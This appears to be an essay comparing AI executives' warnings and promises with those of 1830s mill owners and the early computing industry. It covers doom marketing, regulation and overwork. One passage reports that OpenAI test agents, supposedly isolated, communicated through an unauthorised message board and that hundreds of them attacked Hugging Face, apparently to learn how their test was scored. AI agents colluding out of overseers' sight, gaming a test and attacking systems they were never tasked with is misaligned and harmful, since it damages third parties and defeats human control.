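The journalist Brian Merchant calls such warnings "doom marketing". Katch quotes his main example in *Capitalist Unrealism*. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built a model called Mythos and was withholding it from the public because it was so dangerous. About two months later the company began selling a model of the same class, with safeguards that it said made the model safe for general use. In the meantime it had raised $65 billion, which Merchant does not believe was a coincidence.

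The same events would also be consistent with a company needing two months to build the safeguards and losing two months of sales. The claim of power also seems to have been true. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models have since found a new way to attack the mathematics behind the latest encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. A warning can serve as advertising and still be accurate, so calling it an advertisement does not show that it is false.

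Doom marketing explains some warnings much better than others. A warning that a model can find flaws in encryption makes the product sound valuable. But a model that breaks into another company's computers without instructions makes poor marketing, because it sounds like a liability. After OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

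Anthropic profits from its reputation for caution, and Amodei has explained how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies will copy it. He wants firms to compete on safety. But if caution attracts talented staff, warnings help the company commercially whether or not anyone issues them for that reason.

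### Do they distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The editors assumed that worry about one kind of risk crowds out worry about another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

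Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, so they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. If warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, participants who read them should have become less worried about those harms.

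The headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not change their concern about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

A few headlines in a survey can't reproduce years of news coverage. The experiments also measured concern, and people can be concerned about two things at once, but newspaper front pages and parliamentary timetables have limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, therefore treats the result as evidence against the idea that warnings distract individuals. It leaves open whether warnings affect which subjects get funding, expert attention and regulators'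 time.

A second test compared how strongly different subjects move people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by campaigners who think the risk of extinction is real and want the public to act on it. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

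Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups. Its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. The overall ranking suits the campaigners, who argue that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people and used the test to support that claim. The method only ranks messages against one another, so it does not show that any of them would get a person to write to Congress. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, and one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

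The ranking supports both sides of the argument about distraction. Americans who saw messages about jobs and extinction side by side mostly picked the one about jobs, so extinction is a poor subject for distracting them. But a company that has to talk about some danger might prefer the one least likely to make voters contact their representatives. The survey also took place nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face, when people had no real case of AI agents running out of control to consider.

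Amodei's proposals could distract legislators from other problems with AI. He wants testing for risks from biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security. Congress could pass all of it without touching facial recognition, targeted advertising or copyright, the three subjects that Mulgan says the industry wants people to forget. But so far Congress has not acted on either set of problems, and the warnings have not stopped politicians from raising other problems. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, wants his party to campaign on jobs, data centres and protecting children.

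### Do they invite rules that favour the largest companies?

The charge of regulatory capture (bending the rules to suit the industry) became much easier to examine in the autumn of 2026, because the companies began to say which rules they wanted.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Hassabis backed the general direction. On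 29 September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

Amodei's November essay turned the idea into an outline for a law. Stanton (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block both their release and their internal use. The law would require embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly AI improves across the industry, and companies would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

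David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called this obvious regulatory capture. He argued that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that makers of small custom models cannot. If complying cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04 per cent of OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that brought in $20 million.

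Whether Sacks is right depends on who the law covers. Very few start-ups train frontier models, so a law limited to frontier models would hardly affect them. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which anybody can download and strip of their protections. A law would have to cover smaller models to address that danger, and it would then do the harm Sacks describes.

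His argument works less well against a speed limit, because a compulsory wait affects the company with the strongest model most and gives its rivals time to catch up. OpenAI's proposal would have the same effect. Under it, the labs would agree on a series of limits to AI's abilities and prove that their safeguards work before passing each one. But competition law usually forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei admits that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

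The parts of Amodei's plan that would most clearly benefit American incumbents are strong controls on chip exports to China, blocks on Chinese access to data centres abroad and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. He has serious security reasons for all three, but they would also hold back the companies that compete with Anthropic on price.

Some critics want regulation but object to the people writing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is a fool to reject new rules, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design them.

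### The draft that Anthropic did not publish

In October, Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws on AI, although Anthropic had said it opposed this unless Congress passed rigorous national rules.

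Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from one Republican and one Democrat. He thought the draft might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Sacks makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic wants heavy rules that would crush its small rivals. But the draft contained light rules that would have protected Anthropic from heavier ones. The leak is therefore the best evidence yet for Mulgan's feint, but it gives little support to the idea of a plot against start-ups.

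In Anthropic's defense, the draft's thresholds resembled those in California's laws, and Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the draft left out things the company would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody opens with an ideal bill, but thought these terms were bad even for a compromise. Anthropic promised to revise the text, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

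The company's accounts of the draft are hard to reconcile. In October a spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". In December Amodei said he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). Anthropic may have been disorganised, but the text still shows what the company's lobbyists were prepared to accept.

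### How Washington heard the message

If the warnings were meant to make politicians trust the companies, they failed with both parties. Trump dismissed the September calls as a "conspiracy". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of executives who ask for regulation, "Well, then they should slow down." He thinks the people at the labs have to take responsibility for the risks (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Sacks had already asked why they needed Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

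Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that lawmakers were tired of hearing executives promise prosperity and warn of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. John Curtis, a Republican senator, said the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI to the public. Bernie Moreno, another Republican senator, complained to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary". By contrast, Ro Khanna, a House Democrat, said, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe."

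The promise and the warning are compatible, since a technology that could cure most diseases could also do great damage. In his September essay, Amodei predicts such cures within five to ten years and worries that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. But a listener who already distrusts the speaker hears the first forecast as a sales pitch and the second as a threat. Anthropic gave officials a further reason for suspicion when Amodei attended the White House meeting on 29 September without mentioning safety incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October, and says it did so once its reviews were complete.

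### The case that the warnings are true

The main argument that AI could be catastrophic is far older than the companies. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which is sceptical of the argument, traces it to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 2016, while working at Google, Amodei co-wrote a paper on the risks of AI, five years before he helped found Anthropic.

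Scientists with no AI product to sell share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The same year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of the researchers they contacted did not reply, and experts on AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. Some researchers, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, have called such fears badly exaggerated. Still, given the survey, it is hard to argue that the companies' publicity departments invented the danger.

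The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave the debate firmer evidence. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills at the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. The incident confirms that agents can cooperate to pursue a goal their makers never set, which researchers had predicted for years. Amodei's forecast of what a stronger swarm would do is plausible but unconfirmed.

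Even a true and sincere warning can help to justify a company's power. The warning "this technology may kill us" is, by itself, a reason to stop the people building it. It becomes a reason to support them only when combined with the claim that somebody worse will build it if they don't. Amodei makes this claim when he writes that holding back could leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He may be right, but the claim needs evidence about what other companies and governments would do, which neither the danger of AI nor the sincerity of the warning provides.

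### What the companies have given up

An insincere executive can write an alarming essay as easily as a sincere one. A better test of sincerity is whether a company gives up something valuable that it would have kept if it did not believe its own warnings.

Anthropic has taken the most action that outsiders can identify. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. It has also begun admitting outside evaluators. These steps put it at a real but modest disadvantage in a fast race. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei has suggested the law require.

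Other people who take the danger seriously think Anthropic fails the test. On 18 November more than a thousand people began signing a statement that called it "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement, arranged by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers pointed out that in February the company had dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary.

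The other companies have done less to back up their warnings. OpenAI told Axios in November that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If they do, that will count in its favour. But Brockman, who signed the call for limits, has been one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI. Hassabis supports a global pact and Suleyman has called for regulation, but Google and Microsoft have so far given up nothing as a result. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, about two weeks after registering his own AI company.

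A company that fails the test may still be sincere. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats Anthropic's explanation that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. A company that believes this might keep building AI even though it fears the technology.

This explanation excuses a company for not stopping alone, but not for asking for a weak law, because a law would bind its competitors too. Anthropic's October draft therefore casts more doubt on its sincerity than its refusal to pause does, and the stricter outline that Amodei published in November is better evidence of sincerity than either. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Musk could likewise each support an equally strict law without losing ground to an American rival.

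## What do the three periods share, and where does the comparison break down?

The heads of AI companies sound much like the defenders of the factory and the computing enthusiasts who followed them. But AI executives have also warned that their technology might wipe out humanity and asked for laws that could stop it, which no mill owner of the 1830s did about the spinning mule. The table compares the three periods using five questions.

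| | Factory owners and allies, 1830s | Computing industry, 1990s to 2023 | AI company leaders, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm do they admit? | Skilled men lose their jobs; harm to children mostly denied | "Winners and losers on a massive scale" | Whole classes of jobs may go; AI could escape control |
| What do they promise? | Cheap goods, steady wages, lighter work | Freedom, self-expression, worldwide prosperity | Abundance, cures for disease, perhaps no need to work |
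| Who or what is in charge? | Providence, science and the mill owner | The "Third Wave" and the market | The "takeoff", the race with China, the leading companies |
| What do they offer the losers? | Other jobs, often at lower pay | Self-employment and constant retraining | Wage insurance, basic income or shares, mostly still proposals |
| What do they ask of government? | Free trade and no limit on adults' hours | Deregulation, with private firms in the lead | Data centres, power plants and chip controls; from some, rules for frontier models |

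Each column combines people who disagree. For example, Zuckerberg expects more jobs, while Amodei fears far fewer. Even so, the periods are most alike in what the speakers say controls events. They differ most in what the speakers offer people who lose out and what they ask of governments.

### Arguments that any defender of change might use

Speakers in all three periods described the change as something nobody controlled, but people who weren't selling technology have said the same about other changes. Marx and Engels wrote in 1848 that the workers' victory was inevitable. Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, told his party in 2005 that people might as well debate "whether autumn should follow summer" as debate globalisation.

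The claim has some support, because rivals often arrive at the same invention at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. If one firm doesn't build a machine, another probably will, but that doesn't determine the terms on which people work with it. Power looms would probably have spread through Lancashire whatever anyone said, but the ten-hour day came because people campaigned for it and Parliament voted for it.

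Defenders of machinery also called their opponents ignorant or backward. Charles Knight, who later published Ure's book, did so after the Swing Riots of 1830, when farm labourers across southern England smashed threshing machines. History of Information's *In Response to the Swing Riots Charles Knight Explains How Mechanized Printing* reprints part of his 1831 tract for working men, in which he blamed objections to machines on "a want of knowledge". Knight tried to supply that knowledge in the tract, a 216-page book that cost a shilling. He calculated that a handwritten copy would have cost more than two pounds.

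He was right about books, but the rioters understood threshing. Threshing by hand had given them work in winter. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2020 that riots were more common where farmers had adopted threshing machines, as one would expect if the labourers knew what they were losing.

Critics of technology were called "partisans of the industrial past" in the 1990s, and today they are called "decel" or "doomer". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, makes a more serious accusation. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that an "alarmist warning" about AI had scared people away from an important profession, and that "it did harm". A fall in applications for training, for example, could support his claim. Doctors also call people who refuse vaccines ignorant, often correctly, so accusations like these are not unique to technology companies or always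 unfair.

Knight also set present losses against future gains. He estimated that one printer had replaced two hundred copyists, but within a year or two the demand for cheap books had given far more people work as paper-makers, type-founders and binders. He admitted that the copyists "had to turn their hands to some other trade". Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, has likewise called for pressing ahead "even if there is temporary job displacement to deal with", according to Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry.

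Governments make similar trades when they raise interest rates or build a railway through a village. Economists often judge such changes by a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. The printing press passes easily, even if the copyists got nothing. A defender who has proved that the gains exceed the losses therefore still has to say who will compensate the losers.

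Most defenders have instead left individuals to adjust on their own, as have people outside the technology industry. In 1981, when British unemployment was rising fast, the minister Norman Tebbit recalled that his unemployed father had "got on his bike and looked for work" in the 1930s. So none of these habits of argument is evidence of a doctrine unique to technology companies.

### Learn AI or lose your job

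Huang has given the best-known current version of Tebbit's advice. In an interview at Stanford in April 2026, he said it was unlikely that most people would lose a job to AI, but likely that "most people will lose their job to somebody who uses AI" (Angelo (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won't lose your job to AI*). He had said much the same in May 2025, when he also suggested that AI could bring 40 million people back to work (Fortune, 2025).

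This is sensible advice for one person, but it can't protect everyone. Suppose an insurer has ten clerks, and AI doubles the number of claims each can handle. If the number of claims stays the same, five clerks can do all the work, even if all ten become experts in AI. Learning to use AI helps a clerk be among the five who stay. Pollard noticed a similar flaw in the factory owners' preaching, which promised every worker a rise that only a few could have.

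Huang answers that the amount of work will grow. He says that Nvidia's engineers are busier than ever since they started using AI, and that a job's purpose differs from the tasks that make it up. He even expects AI agents to "harass" and "micromanage" the people they work for (Burleigh, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says that AI agents will make workers busier than ever*). He may be right about software, since people want more programs when they are cheaper. But processing insurance claims faster doesn't create more claims to process, because it doesn't cause drivers to have more accidents.

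Employers can also make the warning come true. In a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, 60 per cent of executives were considering cutting staff who refuse to use AI. Workers who used AI were three times as likely to have had a promotion and a pay rise in the previous year. That could mean that AI made them better at their jobs, that ambitious people adopt new tools sooner, or that managers reward enthusiasm. Nvidia benefits in each case because it sells chips used for AI.

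Srinivas suggests a different way to adapt. He said on a podcast that people don't enjoy their jobs anyway and could use AI to start a "mini-business". Disconnect compares this to Uber's promise that its drivers would be their own bosses. Some people will do well this way, but if AI lets one laid-off bookkeeper start a business alone, it lets all the others do the same, and they will compete for the same customers.

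### Long hours on the way to leisure

According to Ure, spinners owed steady work to their employer and to God. The computing industry described work as a way for creative people to express themselves, and Musk has said work will become optional.

The promise of leisure is much older than Musk. Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, recalls that in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour working week within a century. Britain and the United States have become about as rich as he forecast, but a full-time job still takes most of the week. Altman expects this pattern to continue. He said on a podcast in July 2026 that technology had long promised people more leisure and that "I don't expect AI to change that", as TechRadar reported. Some AI leaders therefore describe a possible future in which work is optional, but the industry has no agreed position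 on it.

For now, many people who build AI work extremely hard. Chinese technology companies made famous the "996" schedule of nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. China's highest court declared this 72-hour week illegal in 2021. Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed "996" model*, found AI start-ups in the United States expecting it of their staff. According to KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley*, some employers make it mandatory or use it to screen recruits. One start-up advertised a job that required working on site seven days a week and came with free housing and a dating service subscription.

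It is harder to say how common such hours are. The venture capitalist Martin Mignot wrote that 996 had "quietly become the norm across tech", and Quartz cited a rise in Saturday spending on company cards in San Francisco as support. But a takeaway meal charged to a company card on a Saturday shows only that someone worked that day. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) adds that the most extreme hours seem confined to a small group of sought-after experts, and that overwork in technology is not new.

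The people who defend these hours seldom call them a moral duty. Mignot pointed to global competition and the speed of AI, and credited another investor, Michael Moritz, with recommending the Chinese schedule to Silicon Valley in 2018, well before ChatGPT (Fortune (2025)). Money is probably at least as important a reason. Some researchers who work 100-hour weeks have become multimillionaires, and several said they hadn't had time to spend any of the money. Weber described a similar pattern of earning money without enjoying it, but a spinner on 25 shillings a week had no prospect of such a fortune.

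Employees of larger companies work long hours too. In TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), which draws on BBC interviews, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic describe stretches of more than 90 hours a week that can last for weeks. A former OpenAI employee said the company had not tried a four-day week. That employee left in 2025, before OpenAI urged other firms to try one in April 2026, so the interview doesn't show whether the company has since followed its own advice.

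In a clearer case, a Meta employee asked in July 2026 whether the time saved by AI could bring back "Meta Days", a cancelled scheme of extra days off. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the question "very dumb" and said he hoped the extra time would go into "even more and cooler stuff" for users. He later apologised for coming down too hard. The Next Web's *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off* (2026) reports that Bosworth could earn up to $921 million in stock options if Meta reaches a value of $9 trillion by 2031, so an extra hour's work may be worth far more to him than to the employee. Mill workers who campaigned for the ten-hour day also argued over who should benefit from faster machines.

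The old doctrine survives least changed among opponents of basic income. In *Tech leaders should focus on job creation, not worker displacement*, Sengupta writes that "the dangers of financially rewarding idleness can scarcely be overstated". He fears that people without work would lose their motivation, skills and ties to others. But he concedes that a guaranteed income could protect them from destitution and free them to care for relatives, volunteer or start a business.

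Under the Poor Law, ratepayers could complain that an idle man lived off their work. If machines did nearly everything, nobody would have to work harder to support him, and that complaint would be much weaker. Sengupta's worry that idleness harms the idle would remain. The OpenResearch trial can't settle whether it does, because recipients kept working almost as much as before. But if unearned income harms people, dividends should harm shareholders too, and few opponents of basic income propose abolishing dividends.

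### Executives who like novels about a world without work

Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, try to explain why an industry with 72-hour weeks would admire stories in which nobody needs a job. They examine executives' liking for Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist who died in 2013. Banks's Culture novels describe a rich and tolerant society without money, run by superintelligent machines called Minds. Musk named his family office after one of them. Hassabis has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", a future after AI has matched human abilities, and Amodei discusses *The Player of Games* in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

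The Culture also has a secret service, Special Circumstances, which deceives and sabotages other societies for what the Minds consider good ends. Boucher and McAvan argue that executives read this without Banks's irony, as permission to do harm now for a better world later. In their view, faith in superintelligence makes the job losses on the way look like a necessary sacrifice. Ure had told workers to expect happiness chiefly in the next life, and Boucher and McAvan jokingly call superintelligence "the digital Jesus". One difference from Ure's promise is that people can check whether abundance has arrived.

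Boucher and McAvan rely mostly on their own reading of the novels and a list of books that executives say they like. They cite no decision that an executive made because of Banks. Amodei cites *The Player of Games* because its hero wins with the Culture's values of fairness and cooperation, which is not an endorsement of dirty tricks. Boucher and McAvan also suggest that this talk may be "a discourse of the elite speaking to itself". If so, it might help executives justify themselves, but it can't explain why anyone else accepts what they do.

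The paper's most alarming argument starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the universe could one day hold 10<sup>58</sup> digital lives. Next to that number, the ten billion people who may be alive in the middle of this century are one part in 10<sup>48</sup>, so Boucher and McAvan conclude that anyone who reasons this way must regard living people as almost worthless. But Bostrom used similar arithmetic in 2003 to argue for caution, calculating that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that reasoning, AI companies should slow down if doing so makes AI even slightly safer, which is the opposite of what the critics fear.

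Boucher and McAvan also called it "absurd" to think that language models were close to general intelligence. Their paper came out in February 2026, before that autumn's AI proofs in mathematics. The promise of abundance now looks less like science fiction than they assumed, which if anything makes their concern about the people who lose out before it arrives more pressing.

### What the mill owners never offered

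Ure openly announced that machines would replace skilled men, so admitting losses in advance is not entirely new. But he was telling factory owners how much they could save, while Amodei warns the public about job losses that he thinks governments should prevent.

Compensation has precedents too, but mostly for property owners. In 1833, the year of the Factory Act, Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners for the abolition of slavery. It gave nothing to the people they had enslaved, and it had no comparable scheme for handloom weavers. Dyson and her co-authors likewise wanted investors in regulated monopolies to have time to adjust, but didn't ask for the same for those monopolies' workers. AI leaders have broken with this pattern by proposing payments to workers, although most of the money depends on laws that Congress hasn't passed. Political pressure, as well as conscience,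 may explain the change, since almost every adult whose job AI threatens can vote, while few weavers could in 1833.

Businesses have asked for regulation before. Theodore Vail, who ran the telephone company AT&T, began to endorse public regulation in 1907, when the alternatives were fierce competition or a government takeover. AT&T then kept its dominance until the 1980s. Experts have also warned about their own work before. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on limits to experiments that combined the genes of different species, but most of them were academics with no product to sell. AI leaders are unusual because they ask for regulation while also warning that their own product could be catastrophic. Neither the factories nor the early computing industry provides a similar case that would help us interpret this.

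### Three cases, chosen with hindsight

This comparison selects industries with a memorable story, which may make stories look more important than they are. Shipping containers did away with most of the work of loading ships by hand, and hardly anyone wrote a manifesto about it. On the west coast of the United States, employers persuaded the dockworkers with money. Under a 1960 agreement, the union let employers bring in machines in return for $29 million over five and a half years towards early retirement and guaranteed earnings.

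Other industries failed despite an appealing story. Nuclear power had government money and the promise of electricity too cheap to meter, but American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978 and did not start again for about thirty years, partly because of cost and partly because of public fear. Evidently an industry can transform work without an ideology, or fail with a good one. All three periods had one, so we can learn from comparing them that the same arguments recur, but not how much those arguments achieved.

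Hindsight also allows people to draw opposite lessons from the industrial revolution. Altman cites it to reassure people, and his critics cite it to alarm them. Both can find support, depending on where they end the comparison, because wages were far behind output in 1840 but were catching up by 1900. Nobody knows whether 2026 resembles 1840, 1900 or neither.

Disconnect's analogy between the automation forecasts of the 2010s and today's AI forecasts is half right. Forecasters then said that robots and self-driving cars would soon eliminate close to half of all jobs. That didn't happen, but Uber and Amazon did use technology to pay workers less and control them more closely. Disconnect concludes that people should also doubt today's forecasts of mass job loss and watch what employers do to pay and conditions. But the earlier forecasts failed largely because the machines weren't good enough,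 and AI can now do a great deal that those machines couldn't. The advice to watch pay and conditions is still good, because employers can weaken workers with powerful technology as easily as with feeble technology.

An analogy with the past is reliable only to the extent that the same cause operates in both cases. Displaced spinners could hope for other work because steam power needed miners, engineers and sailors. Ure also mentioned, as a benefit, that steam engines would free fields that had grown food for horses. The horses did much worse than the spinners, because engines could eventually do almost all of their work more cheaply. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960.

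The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that workers might be replaced as horses were by tractors. Whether he was right depends on how many useful tasks people will still do better or more cheaply than AI, and no one can determine that by studying the 1830s. But even if he was right about jobs, people could protect themselves in ways horses could not, such as by voting or owning shares in the companies whose technology replaces them.

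## Does the public believe these stories?

People are unlikely to vote to protect themselves from a new technology if they accept the industry's account of it, and critics of the AI companies often fear that they do. Historians and sociologists have long disagreed about whether workers ever believed what their employers told them, but pollsters can now ask the public directly.

### Whom do ruling ideas persuade?

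Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in the 1840s that the ruling ideas of every age are the ideas of its ruling class. Later Marxists used this to argue that workers in rich countries had not rebelled because they had come to see the world as their employers did. The British sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner attacked this explanation in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), arguing that ruling ideas mainly unite the ruling class itself.

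*The New Questions of Subjectivity*, Therborn's review of the book, sets out their case. In the Middle Ages, Catholic teaching did little to win over peasants, but its rules about the family helped landowners control who inherited land. In early industrial Britain, employers' doctrines had little effect on working-class culture because employers had few means of spreading them. Workers turned up because they needed wages, a pressure Marx called the "dull compulsion of economic relations". Ure's book fits this account, since he wrote it at the request of former pupils who owned or managed factories.

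Preachers could persuade only the people who came to hear them. *Ideology and Classes*, a summary of a 1978 article by Abercrombie and Turner, reports that in discussing Methodism they doubted churches could dispense the "opium of the masses" while working-class people stayed away. Horace Mann, who reported on the 1851 national census of worship, also noticed very few artisans in the congregations of large towns. But about two million children went to Sunday school by then, so many workers heard the lessons about punctuality and obedience when they were young.

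The book has other weaknesses. The journalist Ferdinand Mount (1985), in *How to stay on top*, agreed with its conclusion but complained of an "embarrassingly thin trickle" of evidence, such as a single study of union leaders in Edinburgh. Therborn objected that the three sociologists never showed that the Marxists they named held the view the book refuted. Hill himself later wrote that the 1980s appeared to challenge the book's conclusions, as Margaret Thatcher's supporters set out to renew Britain's ruling ideas.

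### Machine-breakers and petitioners

The Luddites are good evidence that at least some workers rejected the employers' story. Between 1811 and 1813, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England broke machines at night. In Nottinghamshire, stocking-makers smashed the frames of employers who cut pay or made shoddy goods, and often left other frames in the same village alone. They objected to how employers used the machines. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, attacked the shearing frames that were replacing them. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the troubled districts, so it evidently did not trust sermons to keep order.

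Supporters of the Ten Hours movement held public meetings, petitioned Parliament and argued that long hours kept children from school and mothers from their families. When the factory commissioners came to Leeds in 1833, a procession of factory children met them to demand a ten-hour law. Adults organised the march, so it is weak evidence of what the children thought, but it shows that those adults did not share Ure's view of the mills. The campaigners accepted much of the owners' morality, including its respect for religion and education, and argued that the mills violated it.

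E. P. Thompson counted both movements among the popular agitations of the period. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), he argued that between 1780 and 1832 most English working people came to feel that they shared interests opposed to those of their rulers and employers. He wanted to rescue the Luddites and the handloom weavers from "the enormous condescension of posterity", which remembers only the winners. But people who organise, publish or get arrested leave more records than others do, and most workers never broke a machine. Their silence could mean that they agreed with their employers, were afraid or were too tired to care.

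### Polite in public

To learn what such silence concealed, the political scientist James Scott spent fourteen months in a Malaysian rice-farming village of seventy households for *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Combine harvesters had arrived in 1976 and eliminated two-thirds of the paid work open to smallholders and landless labourers. The poor mostly conformed in front of the rich, but among themselves they gossiped about their wealthy neighbours, gave them rude nicknames and accused them of meanness. Scott later called the polite performance the "public transcript" and the private talk the "hidden transcript", terms that Diggit Magazine's *Hidden transcripts* explains.

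Scott's best evidence comes from a state law that required farmers to hand over a tenth of their rice harvest as an Islamic tithe. According to his essay *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* (1989), they delivered less than a fifth of what they owed. Some never registered their land, while others brought damp rice mixed with straw and stones. Most still gave voluntary tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbours and harvest workers, so they were not simply unwilling to part with rice. Nobody rioted or petitioned, but the lack of protest was poor evidence that farmers supported the official tithe.

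Scott's approach risks treating protest as proof of dissent and obedience as a way of hiding it, in which case no behaviour could show that people believe their rulers. His evidence from the tithe is convincing because he could compare what farmers owed with what they delivered. Anonymous surveys offer a similar check on opinions about AI, since a clerk can tell a pollster what she would not tell a manager who has just announced an AI system.

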